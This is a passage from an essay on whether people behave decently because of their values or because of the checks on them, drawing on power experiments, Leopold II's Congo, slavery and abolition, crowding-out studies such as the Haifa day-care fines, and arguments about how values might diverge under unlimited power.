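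In the bicycle model, power reveals values if it lowers F or raises the gain from taking while w stays the same, and it changes values if it changes w. The results of Chen and DeCelles and their colleagues fit the first reading fairly well, because people used power in ways that matched what they had said about themselves earlier. On this reading, some people should behave better when they gain power, since it also removes obstacles to generosity. For example, a clerk who would like to waive a poor man's fee may not be able to do so until he becomes head of the office.

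The second reading also has some support. Mead et al. (2018) found that gaining power increased the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism among people with high testosterone. Foulk and his colleagues found that the same employees reported treating co-workers more abusively on days when a short exercise had made them feel powerful than on days without it. They also reported that others were ruder to them on those days, so the exercise may have changed what they noticed as well as what they did. Because the effect came and went from day to day, it also looks more like a mood than a change in values.

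People may also revise their principles to suit what they have done. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* describes an experiment by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval (2012), who asked people what a fair division would be, had them play for money, and then asked again. Players adjusted their principles to their actions, and those who had behaved selfishly from a strong bargaining position adjusted them the most. A ruler who does this for thirty years may end up with principles that would have shocked him when he was young.

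If power only reveals values, the behaviour of powerful people is direct evidence of how tolerable they are without checks. If power makes people care less about others, their behaviour reflects those altered values and makes ordinary values look worse than they are. The difference matters little to the colleagues of a man who shouts at them after his promotion, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what ordinary human values would lead to if power did not change them.

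If a man becomes rude after a promotion, demoting him wouldn't show whether power had changed him, because he would have good reason to be polite again either way. One would have to know how he behaved when no one was watching, both before the promotion and after the demotion. If he used to return lost wallets and now keeps them, power has probably changed him.

It isn't always clear that power changing a person's values is different from power revealing them. Suppose a man sincerely cared about his colleagues, but only as equals, and would always have stopped caring once they were beneath him. We could say that power changed his values, or that he never valued his colleagues for their own sake and only valued being on good terms with people who mattered. The case of Leopold II raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

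### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. Under the constitution, nothing he did as king took effect unless a minister also signed it. During his reign, parliament restricted child labour and gave the vote to all men over 25, though some got more than one vote. From 1885 he was also sovereign of the Congo Free State, where he answered to no parliament. The European powers and the United States had recognised the territory, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium, as his.

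Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) describes forced rubber collection in the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium. When demand rose in the 1890s, Leopold's officials and the companies he licensed set quotas for villages. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and burned villages that refused. Officers required soldiers to account for their cartridges by producing a severed right hand for each one used, so soldiers who had missed or gone hunting sometimes cut hands off living people. Hochschild accepts an estimate that the population fell by about half, or some ten million people, through killing, hunger, disease and a collapse in births. Nobody had taken a census, and other historians think the number can't be known.

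In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast by the number of people whose support Leopold needed. A ruler who depends on a large part of the population can't afford to bribe them all, so he does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as schools and safe streets. A ruler who depends on a few people can pay them well and neglect the rest. In Belgium, Leopold depended on governments that needed wide support. In the Congo, he needed only his officials and soldiers, whom he could pay with the profits from rubber. The same man ruled both countries in the same years, so a difference in character can't explain why he ruled them so differently.

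We can learn very little about Leopold from the Belgian reforms, however, because parliament passed them and he had limited means of stopping it. His good record at home largely reflects other people's decisions rather than his own restraint. Belgium was also not always governed gently, since its soldiers shot striking workers in 1886.

Bueno de Mesquita wrote his paper to oppose a rival explanation, which is racism. Leopold may have cared somewhat about Belgians' suffering and hardly at all about Africans'. If so, the two countries differed in whom he ruled as well as in how many people he depended on, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of the checks. Later events suggest that the checks mattered too. After Belgium took over the colony in 1908, hostage-taking and mutilation declined, although Belgian politicians were presumably still racist. Forced labour continued, however,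 and the decline may be partly because wild rubber was running out.

Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, also plundered the country while ruling it from 1965 to 1997 with the support of a small circle. So a ruler can rob the Congo without despising Africans. But Mobutu didn't repeat the horrors of the rubber trade, and racism may help explain those. Hochschild reports a similar system of forced rubber collection, with similar losses of life, in the French territory across the river. France was a republic whose government answered to voters, but Africans in the territory could not vote, so this check did little to protect them.

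Leopold never went to the Congo, and people find it easier to order cruelty than to carry it out, so distance may explain how he could live with what was done there. But it can't explain how he found enough men to run his system, because his officers saw the hostages and the severed hands for themselves, and many of them carried on for years.

Leopold could also have been ignorant of the abuses at first, but this became implausible once the American writer George Washington Williams had published an open letter to him about them in 1890 and missionaries had sent further reports. In 1896 Leopold appointed a commission to protect the Congolese, but according to Hochschild it met only twice and none of its members lived in the main rubber areas. If he didn't know the details, he seems to have avoided learning them, like the dictators who left the stranger's payments hidden. Before handing over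 the colony, he had his officials burn its archives for days.

Leopold probably cared very little about the Congolese in either of his roles. As king of the Belgians he had no opportunity to show it, and in the Congo nobody who cared more could stop him until an international campaign had made the colony a scandal. He was therefore tolerable when others could check him, but his values were far from enough to make him tolerable when they could not. He is only one man, though, and most people in his place would not have spent years looking for a colony to own.

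### What autocrats show

Dictators are an unusual sample of people because they have usually fought for power. Hereditary monarchs are a better sample, since they can inherit a throne without wanting it or being ruthless, although they have odd upbringings and people flatter them from birth. Some were murderous and others were mild. It's hard to count how many there were of each, because historians disagree about particular kings and medieval kings are hard to compare with modern ones.

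In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured how much individual rulers affect economic growth. They studied countries whose leaders had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with how the economy is doing. Growth changed after these deaths in autocracies, for better or worse, but not noticeably in democracies. Growth doesn't measure decency, since a brutal ruler can preside over a boom. Still, we would expect this result if constraints keep differences between leaders from affecting millions of people.

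Even absolute rulers have to fear somebody. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of them removed by insiders such as ministers and army officers. Ronald Wintrobe calls the ruler's problem the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more his subjects fear him, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, so he can't find out who supports him and who is waiting for a chance to remove him. He responds by repressing some people and buying the loyalty of others, often more of them than he needs to.

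A ruler's cruelty or kindness is ambiguous evidence of his values. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his nineteen brothers strangled. He may have been cruel, but any of them could have become the figurehead of a revolt, and earlier sultans had killed their brothers for that reason. In the following century, the throne began to pass to the eldest male of the dynasty, and sultans mostly confined their brothers instead of killing them. Sultans probably had not become much fonder of their brothers. Similarly, a dictator may build hospitals because he is fond of his people or because he is afraid of them.

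Past autocrats are a poor guide to how a ruler with nothing to fear would behave, because he would not need purges or hospitals to stay in power. A person who took over the world with the help of AI might be such a ruler, since he might not depend on soldiers or informers.

### Farmed animals

Even people who have never sought power over anyone have it over animals. Farm animals can't sue, go on strike, warn others away from a farm or effectively fight back. Human beings kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. The farmers and their customers are mostly ordinary people, and nobody selected them for cruelty.

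A farmer depends on his hens for eggs, but this protects them only as far as their suffering costs him money. In a conventional battery cage, each hen has less space than a sheet of A4 paper. Crowding can be profitable even when it makes each hen lay fewer eggs, because more hens fit into the building. The farmer then gains from conditions that harm the hens, and they have no way to make him take their interests into account.

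Most customers don't seem indifferent when asked, either. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the treatment of animals, 75 per cent of American adults said they usually bought animal products from humanely treated animals. The same group estimates that about 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. People mean different things by humane treatment, but it is hard to find a definition that makes both figures true. Many customers probably don't know how the animals live, though they could find out in a few minutes if they wanted to. They may also think, with some reason, that one person's shopping makes no difference.

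The treatment of hens supports the objection that people are tolerable to one another because of the checks on them. People who are kind to their neighbours, and who say they care about animals, pay for hens to be treated in ways they would think monstrous if anyone did the same to a neighbour. Unlike a hen, a neighbour can complain, retaliate and stop helping them.

He also differs in being human, which limits what the case can show. Most people sincerely believe that a hen matters much less than a person, and many would still believe it after long reflection. Their treatment of hens is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a helpless human, and better evidence of what happens to any being to which human values give only a little weight. Such a being does quite badly even when nobody wishes it harm, because people's convenience so often outweighs its interests.

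Yet animals have also gained legal protection without being able to threaten people or offer them anything in return. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a law against selling eggs from caged hens, and pork and veal from closely confined animals, although they could expect to pay more for their food. Voting for the law demanded little of each person, since a single vote almost never decides the result, and many of the same people had presumably been buying the cheaper eggs. But their concern was strong enough to change the law, which then bound everyone, including those who had voted against it.

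Animals tend to have the least legal protection where protecting them would cost the most. American law is far stricter about what people may do to a dog than about what they may do to an animal raised for food. The main law on humane slaughter requires slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs unconscious before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to poultry, which make up the great majority of the animals killed.

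### Slavery

Slavery avoids some of the doubts about evidence from the treatment of animals, because the victims were people, and everyone who owned them could see that they talked, grieved and loved their children. It was also common, and Orlando Patterson writes in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) that every region of the earth has had it at some time. In the American slave states in 1860, about a quarter of free families owned slaves, and nearly four million people were enslaved. Many owners had inherited their slaves. Owners were therefore much more typical than dictators, and their behaviour is better evidence of what ordinary people do with nearly complete power over others.

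Some slaveholders gave up their power over the people they owned. In 1782, Virginia made it easier for owners to free their slaves. The state's free black population grew from perhaps two or three thousand to about 20,000 by 1800, though part of that growth came from births and from people buying their own freedom. About 346,000 people there were still enslaved. In 1791 Robert Carter, one of the largest slaveholders, began to free about 500 people, at great cost to himself and to the annoyance of his neighbours. Thousands of other Virginians could legally have done the same, but most freed nobody.

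Free Virginians also faced checks, however, and law and reputation pushed owners towards keeping people in slavery. In 1806 the state ordered newly freed people to leave within a year, so an owner who freed a man might separate him from his family. Neighbours disapproved of emancipation, and creditors could seize slaves as payment for debts. Owners also feared revolt, and some of their cruelty came from that fear, as it does with autocrats. Without these pressures, some owners might have behaved better.

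We also don't know what values slaveholders would have had without slavery. White Americans developed elaborate theories of racial inferiority while profiting from slavery. If owning people taught slaveholders to care less about them, their record shows how power can change people's values as well as how people with their original values would have acted. Either way, people who were decent to their equals enslaved others for generations and mostly thought well of themselves.

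### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

British ships carried more than three million captive Africans across the Atlantic before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Over the following decades, Britain also tried to stop other countries' traders with treaties, payments and naval patrols. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that about 5,000 British sailors and soldiers died in the campaign, and that it cost an average of nearly 2 per cent of national income a year over sixty years. Most of that cost came from handicapping Britain's own sugar colonies while their competitors went on importing slaves, rather than from naval spending.

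The Africans Britain was trying to protect could not reward it for helping them or punish it for failing to. Some historians have looked for a selfish motive. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition came when the West Indian colonies were already in decline and mattered less to the British economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament ended it. If Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of the cost is even roughly right, Britain probably did not profit from the campaign.

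Enslaved people did resist, and the revolution in Haiti had frightened slaveholders elsewhere. Fear of more revolts probably helped the abolitionists' case in the colonies. But that fear doesn't explain why people in Manchester, who had nothing to fear from a revolt in Jamaica, signed petitions by the thousand and gave up West Indian sugar.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that the campaign's core supporters were religious Dissenters and evangelicals, who were motivated by the belief that slavery was one sign of their own society's corruption, rather than by an equal concern for all human beings. Because Parliament was closely divided, governments needed the votes of the members who belonged to this group, and acted against the slave trade to get them. Most of the public would probably not have chosen to pay so much. The campaign was driven by values, but they were the values of a determined minority,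 and they affected policy because other politicians could not govern without that minority's support.

Most of the people who stopped the slave trade had not profited from it. Hardly any slave traders quit out of conscience. Other citizens used the law and the navy against them, so the abolitionists' values became a check on the traders. If one man had owned both the slave ships and the navy, the abolitionists would have had to persuade him to give up the trade.

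They were also prepared to compromise with the owners. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, to compensate the slaveholders. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former masters without pay for several more years.

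## Whether institutions form the values they restrain

Many of Britain's abolitionists learned in chapel that slavery was a sin, and many Virginian slaveholders learned at home that the people they owned were inferior. Both groups got their values partly from the institutions around them, as everybody does. This suggests an objection to asking whether values or checks make people tolerable to one another. Courts, markets and neighbours restrain people, but growing up among them may also change what people care about. If so, we can't imagine people without courts and assume that courts had no part in forming their values.

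### Restraint, training and crowding out

A check may restrain people without changing their values. This is the assumption in the bicycle model, where the expected penalty F can change while w, the weight a person gives to other people's losses, stays the same. But a check may also teach people a norm that they internalise, in which case a high F gradually raises their w. Or a check may weaken the values it replaces, which economists call *crowding out*. For example, people who used to watch each other's bicycles may stop once the street has a guard, in which case a high F lowers their w.

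The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and laws affect which preferences people acquire, as well as the choices they make. Economists usually took preferences as given, and Bowles thought they had paid too little attention to how institutions train people's values or crowd them out.

We can test these possibilities by comparing people who lose a check after living with it for years to similar people who never had it. If the check only restrained the first group, the two groups should now behave alike. If it trained them, they should behave better than the second group, and if it crowded out their values, they should behave worse. Observing a city before and after its police go on strike isn't enough to distinguish the three, because conduct can get worse in every case.

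Checks can both train a value and crowd it out in the same person. A father who beats his daughter for lying may teach her to value honesty towards her friends, but to see honesty towards him only as a way to avoid a beating.

### Markets and fairness to strangers

People who buy and sell for a living depend on strangers who can take their business elsewhere. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and 13 co-authors tested whether such people are also fairer when they don't have to be. They studied 2,148 people from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, villagers in Papua New Guinea, and wage workers in Ghana and Missouri. They measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of its calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share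 ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri.

In an anonymous dictator game played with a day's local wage, the average gift ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money across populations. Involvement in markets accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Other things equal, people in a community that bought all its food gave about 17 percentage points more than people in one that bought none. Christians and Muslims gave about 6 points more than followers of local religions, but this result is shaky because few participants followed a local religion and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent.

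Henrich and his co-authors think the larger gifts in the dictator game reflect internalised norms, since the recipient cannot refuse. Offers in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, also rose with involvement in markets. They rose just as steeply after the researchers adjusted for how readily each community rejected low offers, so fear of refusal does not seem to explain the pattern.

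But the researchers did not assign these communities to their markets, and people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade with them. There were also exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who bought only 1 per cent of their food but still gave relatively large gifts. The Sursurunga, from the same country, behaved similarly. Across the whole sample, markets, religion, income and the other things the researchers measured explained only about a tenth of the differences between individuals' gifts.

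The game may also measure how people treat strangers more than how much they care about others in general. A Hadza man who keeps most of the cash he is given in an anonymous game may share meat freely with everyone in his camp. If markets train people, they may train them to extend to strangers the fairness they already show their friends.

Random assignment gives cleaner evidence, though over a much shorter time. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had some people play repeated games in which cooperation was to their advantage and others play games in which it wasn't. When everyone then played one-off games with strangers, people from the cooperative games were more generous, although generosity no longer benefited them. This is a kind of training, but it took less than an hour, and the effect may have faded just as quickly.

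Henrich and his co-authors also found a hint of crowding out. When they added a third player who could pay to fine a stingy giver, the average gift usually fell. They don't settle on a reason, but perhaps some givers felt that ensuring fairness was now the third player's job.

### The Kuba Kingdom

In the early 17th century, an outsider named Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom by uniting villages and small chieftaincies in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The kingdom had taxes, police, juries and courts of appeal. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river, never had a central state, though they had migrated to the region with some of the Kuba and traced their descent to the same mythical ancestor.

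Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, used this as a natural experiment. They found 499 people in the city of Kananga whose families came from the kingdom or from just outside it, 80 of them Kuba. Because they all now lived in the same city, any difference in their conduct was more likely to come from what their families had passed on than from the police around them.

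Each participant sat alone in a tent with thirty banknotes totalling 3,000 francs, worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black sides and three white ones. Before each roll, the participant silently picked a colour, so nobody else could know which it was. If that colour came up, the note was theirs, and otherwise it belonged to somebody else, such as a stranger in the city or the provincial government. Honest people would have given away half the money on average, but these participants gave away only a third. Kuba participants gave away less than the rest. In the closest comparison, between the Lele and the Kuba groups that shared their ancestry, the gap was about 165 francs after adjusting for age and sex. In another game, where participants could pocket some of the money unseen, 10 per cent of the Kuba did so, compared with 3.8 per cent of everyone else.

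Lowes and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. In the model, parents care how their children behave, but teaching a child to dislike cheating takes effort. Parents have less reason to make that effort if the state will keep the child honest anyway. The researchers also asked participants which qualities children should learn at home. Kuba participants named fewer of the four qualities most closely related to following rules (obedience, responsibility, respect for others and unselfishness) than Lele participants did, a gap of 16 percentage points. For qualities such as imagination and independence, the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

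The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who lived among the Lele, reported far more quarrelling and violence there than in the Kuba Kingdom. If Lowes and colleagues are right, the Kuba nevertheless cared less about the rules than the Lele did, because the Kuba state produced good conduct and made the corresponding values less necessary. The two peoples' conduct at home would therefore probably have misled a visitor about their values.

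But the evidence for this is thin. The closest comparison involved only 105 people, and its results are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 26 to 304 francs. Only 8 Kuba and 16 others stole. The Kuba also gave as much as everyone else in ordinary dictator games, so any loss seems to have been in respect for rules rather than concern for other people. The researchers found no sign that income, migration or colonial railways explained the difference, but they can't say which part of the kingdom's government was responsible.

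Other states may have had the opposite effect. In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016), Sascha Becker and colleagues compared people living on either side of the old border of the Habsburg Empire, which had a reputation for honest officials. Nearly ninety years after the empire collapsed, people on the former Habsburg side still trusted courts and police more and reported paying fewer bribes. Values formed under the empire may have outlived it, or the courts on that side may still be better.

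Lowes and colleagues mention other studies in which good institutions and honest habits go together, and suggest that honest people may be the ones who build good institutions. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, a brief version of their study from the Cato Institute, describes the effect of institutions on norms as an open field of inquiry. Even Tabellini's model doesn't always predict crowding out. If the state mainly enforces honesty between socially distant people, parents may put more effort into teaching it. Markets also bring distant people together, so the Kuba study and the market studies could both be right.

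### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late, forcing a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late collections per centre each week.

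| | Before the fine | Last four weeks of the fine | Four weeks after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

In the popular interpretation, the fine turned lateness into something parents could buy, and their sense of obligation didn't return when the fine ended. If that is what happened, a check that charged parents less than the price of an hour of babysitting weakened a value within a few weeks.

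But Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that needs no change in values. The parents' contract stated the closing time but not the penalty for missing it. Parents may have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel their child. When the centre announced a small fine instead, they learned that this was probably the worst they had to fear. If so, the fine lowered F in the bicycle model. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still knew that any penalty was likely to be mild.

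Critics have also questioned the data themselves. In a complaint quoted by Econlib, an economics website, the economist Ariel Rubinstein uses this study as an example of behavioural economists accepting "intuitive and 'sexy' results" too readily. The blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) quotes Nick Brown, who finds it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. He notes that the number of children at each centre appears never to change in 20 weeks. This may mean little, because the paper gives only one total for each centre, which could be its enrolment. Brown also says that the researchers promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres and then lost the list of names.

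In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, an unpublished draft, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres, and this time the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose with the fine, as before, and rose further after the fine ended. The new data also covered individual families, and the increase was largest among those who had often been late already. This doesn't show whether guilt or fear had been holding families back, because in either case those who were often late may have had the most to gain from being late more often.

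A reader's comment under *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* quotes the abstract of an online survey that failed to reproduce the effect. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would go back to their old habits if it were removed. But they were imagining themselves as parents, and people may not foresee that a fine would make them feel better about being late.

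The evidence for crowding out extends beyond Haifa. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's moral motives, and less often strengthened them. They distinguish two ways this can happen. An incentive may change how people see a situation while the incentive is in place, so that a paid volunteer treats the work as a job, or it may change what they have learned to want. Only the second change would last after the incentive is gone. Most experiments end too soon to tell the two apart.

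### Where kindness came from

One version of the objection concerns conditions that existed before any court or market. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that human kindness comes from the circumstances of our ancestors, who lived in groups and had to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. They guess that because another ape's brain is hard to predict but resembles one's own, our ancestors evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in the other's place, and that they did not keep this imagining fully separate from their own feelings, which is why we wince when somebody else drops a rock on his toe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe friendship as a distant result of the need for allies.

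Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a decent guess at a more complicated story, and they think it could easily have gone differently. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they began to live in large groups might have evolved to help each relative in exact proportion to the genes they shared, and never have felt anything for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI with a quite different history is unlikely to become kind on its own.

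If they are right, mutual dependence restrained our ancestors and also helped to give them some of their values. The reason a trait evolved can differ from the reason a person acts, so this origin doesn't make kindness a disguised form of self-interest. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents to spread their genes, yet adoptive parents love children who carry none of theirs, and few would love them less if they learned why the feeling evolved. A woman who sits up all night with a dying friend will get nothing from him in return, and she probably isn't thinking about allies. She cares about him for his own sake, so whatever produced her kindness, it is a value by the definition used here.

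### Whether a value outlasts its cause

Some things persist after their cause has gone, while others last only as long as their cause does. A man who moves from Italy to Canada at thirty will probably speak Italian until he dies, even if he seldom hears it. His children may speak it badly, and his grandchildren not at all. Some cave fish descend from fish whose eyes evolved in daylight. One generation in the dark did not remove the eyes, but over many generations the fish went blind.

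Knowing that her parents' punishments made a woman honest doesn't tell us whether she would stay honest without checks. That depends on what keeps her honest now. If she thinks about the people a lie would hurt, she may need no further support, but if she mostly enjoys her friends' good opinion, she may stop being honest soon after she no longer needs friends. Even she may not know which motive keeps her honest, since she has never had to do without either.

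The same question applies to whole societies. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in a God who made all human beings helped to end slavery, and they regret that people seem to have needed it. Many people now believe in human equality without the religion. According to If Anyone Builds It, nobody knows whether a society can keep this up for a century or two, because hardly any has tried. Belief in equality may now have enough other support, from laws, schools and arguments people find convincing. Or it may weaken a little with each generation, like the emigrant's Italian.

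### A day, a lifetime and many generations

Suppose a woman has w = 0.6 in the bicycle model, a little above the 0.5 she needs to stay honest when F is zero. Suppose also that half of her concern for others is permanent, while the other half depends on living among people who enforce the rules and would halve every ten years without them. On the first day without checks, her w is still 0.6 and she stays honest. After about six years it falls below 0.5, and she starts taking bicycles. An observer who watched her for only the first year would think that she needed no checks.

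Crowding out would instead make a short test too pessimistic. If a strong state has led parents to stop teaching honesty, adults who never learned it may behave very badly just after the state collapses. But parents who can no longer rely on the police have a reason to start teaching it again, and their children may turn out more honest than they are.

A day without checks therefore tests the values people have now, including any that checks have taught them. The main difficulty with this test, as with strikes and occupations, is that people expect the checks to come back.

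There are two questions about how a man would behave over thirty years without checks. The first is how he would behave if he kept his present values, and the second is how he would actually behave, given that his values might change. The diplomats in New York broke more rules the longer they stayed, and power may change people too. Unchecked tolerability, as defined here, concerns only the first question. Someone deciding whether to give a man absolute power for life also needs to answer the second, and should worry more if the man needs other people to keep him decent.

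The first question no longer makes sense over many generations. If Copenhagen had gone without police for two hundred years after 1944, nobody alive at the end would have grown up under the old laws or known anyone who had. Whether they were gentle or murderous, a historian could learn a great deal from them about what kind of people grow up without police. But their conduct would not show how the Copenhageners of 1944 would have behaved without checks, because those people's values would have died out long before.

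## From limited power to unlimited power

Someone who used advanced technology to take over the world would be further from ordinary life than any diplomat, slaveholder or king. He would lose the last of the checks on him and gain options that nobody has ever had. He might be able to design new kinds of mind, change what people want or settle other galaxies. In the bicycle model, losing the checks reduces F to zero. The model does not include the new options, and how a man behaves with bicycles is weak evidence of how he would use them.

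Nobody has observed a person with unlimited power, so writers on the subject have to argue from what people are like now. Some of their premises have much better support than others.

### How decent values could come apart

The pessimistic argument has four steps.

1. Most people's value systems agree about familiar cases.
2. Someone with enough power can choose among far more possible futures than anyone has considered, and the one he ranks highest will probably be unfamiliar.
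3. In unfamiliar cases, value systems that used to agree can disagree completely.
4. So the best future by one person's values may be worthless or terrible by another's, even if the two had always got on well.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, Slate Star Codex, 2018) illustrates the third step with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from the worst possible to the best possible. Latin American countries rank highest for positive emotion, and African countries for how meaningful people find their lives. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child who learns the word "happy" from clear cases like that one might attach it mainly to satisfaction with life or mainly to cheerful feelings. The two usually go together, so nobody would notice which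 meaning she had learned until someone asked her whether Finland was happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, agree with religious believers that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Given unlimited power, he jokes, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. He compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco Bay, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region, so a passenger who has never gone beyond the shared stretch has had no reason to care which line he is on.

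Carlsmith gives a more abstract version of the argument, which writers on AI call *extremal Goodhart*. Suppose two ways of ranking futures agree over a limited range of options. If someone searches a much larger range for the top option in one ranking, and the agreement breaks down there, the option they find could rank anywhere in the other. It might as well be a random arrangement of matter, which most people would find worthless. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because its defenders still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

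His examples are people who seem very alike. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. They read the same blogs, think in similar ways, and would probably both pay for pain relief in a hospital. But if they controlled the universe, the first group would fill it with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Even the classical utilitarians might split into factions over slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, each thinking the others were wasting the galaxies.

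How bad this would be depends on how people combine the things they value. Suppose Anna gives bliss a weight of 0.6 and knowledge 0.4, Ben does the reverse, and each unit of matter can produce one unit of either. As long as there are easy ways to get more of both, such as curing diseases, they want the same things. After that, Anna would turn all the remaining matter into bliss, and Ben would turn it into knowledge. Still, Ben values Anna's universe at 0.4 per unit of matter and his own at 0.6, so he loses only a third of the value if she decides. If he instead multiplies bliss by knowledge, because he thinks neither is worth anything without the other, her universe is worth nothing to him.

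The person with the strongest grip usually has strong arms too, even if not the strongest. Alexander suspects that morality often doesn't work this way. The believers, for example, would find a universe of drugged rats abominable. Carlsmith is less gloomy about people in general, and expects many of them to produce something far better than a worthless future.

Everyday life provides plenty of evidence for the first step, though some of the agreement may itself come from checks. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that people with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

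The theories that philosophers have written down support the third step, because the best universe clearly differs from one theory to another. It is conjecture that most people's values resemble those theories, or that a human ruler would search for the arrangement of the universe he ranked highest. People who become very rich seldom maximise anything so consistently.

### Kind people with unlimited power

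The confound is a worry that checks hide bad motives, but the pessimistic argument would apply even if everyone's motives were good and visible. Someone with w = 1 in the bicycle model cares as much about other people's losses as about her own, and would leave the bicycle alone even with no penalty. But the model treats what counts as a loss as given. If she believes that people in permanent bliss lose nothing when they lose their friends and memories, she might out of kindness put everyone in that state, even though they would regard it as the end of their lives.

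Secretly watching people can help separate the effect of their values from the effect of the checks on them, but it helps much less in predicting what they would do with unlimited power. The kind woman has never had to decide what to do with a galaxy, and she may not know what she would choose.

In a later essay, Carlsmith says that classical utilitarianism, taken to the limit, would give its followers reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. But he thinks ordinary human ethics contains something such theories leave out. Nice people give some weight to what others want simply because those people want it. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their garages. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but good liberals will leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector.

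A ruler who kept this attitude would be tolerable even if he disagreed with everyone about the best use of the universe, as long as he left other people enough room to live as they liked. If most people would keep it as rulers, the differences between their ideals matter much less.

The evidence that people would still treat others decently if they had unlimited power is mixed. Carlsmith mentions an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped by slow-moving aliens who had something like factory farms. Yudkowsky supposed that Fridman would not slaughter them all to escape, and Fridman eventually agreed. But saying so in an interview required no sacrifice. Slaveholders also respected the property and privacy of their free neighbours, but not of the people they owned.

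### The best future and an acceptable one

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive, prosper and still miss most of what it might have achieved. In one of the essays, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. A future has exactly half that value if it is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

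Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, happy, free and at peace, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that on most moral views this future probably isn't even mostly great, though most people would be delighted with it.

One reason is scale. They estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. For someone who thinks that twice as many good lives are twice as good, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

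The other reason is that a single flaw may spoil everything else. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but its value is only 0.02. With five independent factors drawn at random, the average value is about 0.03, while one future in a thousand reaches about 0.48.

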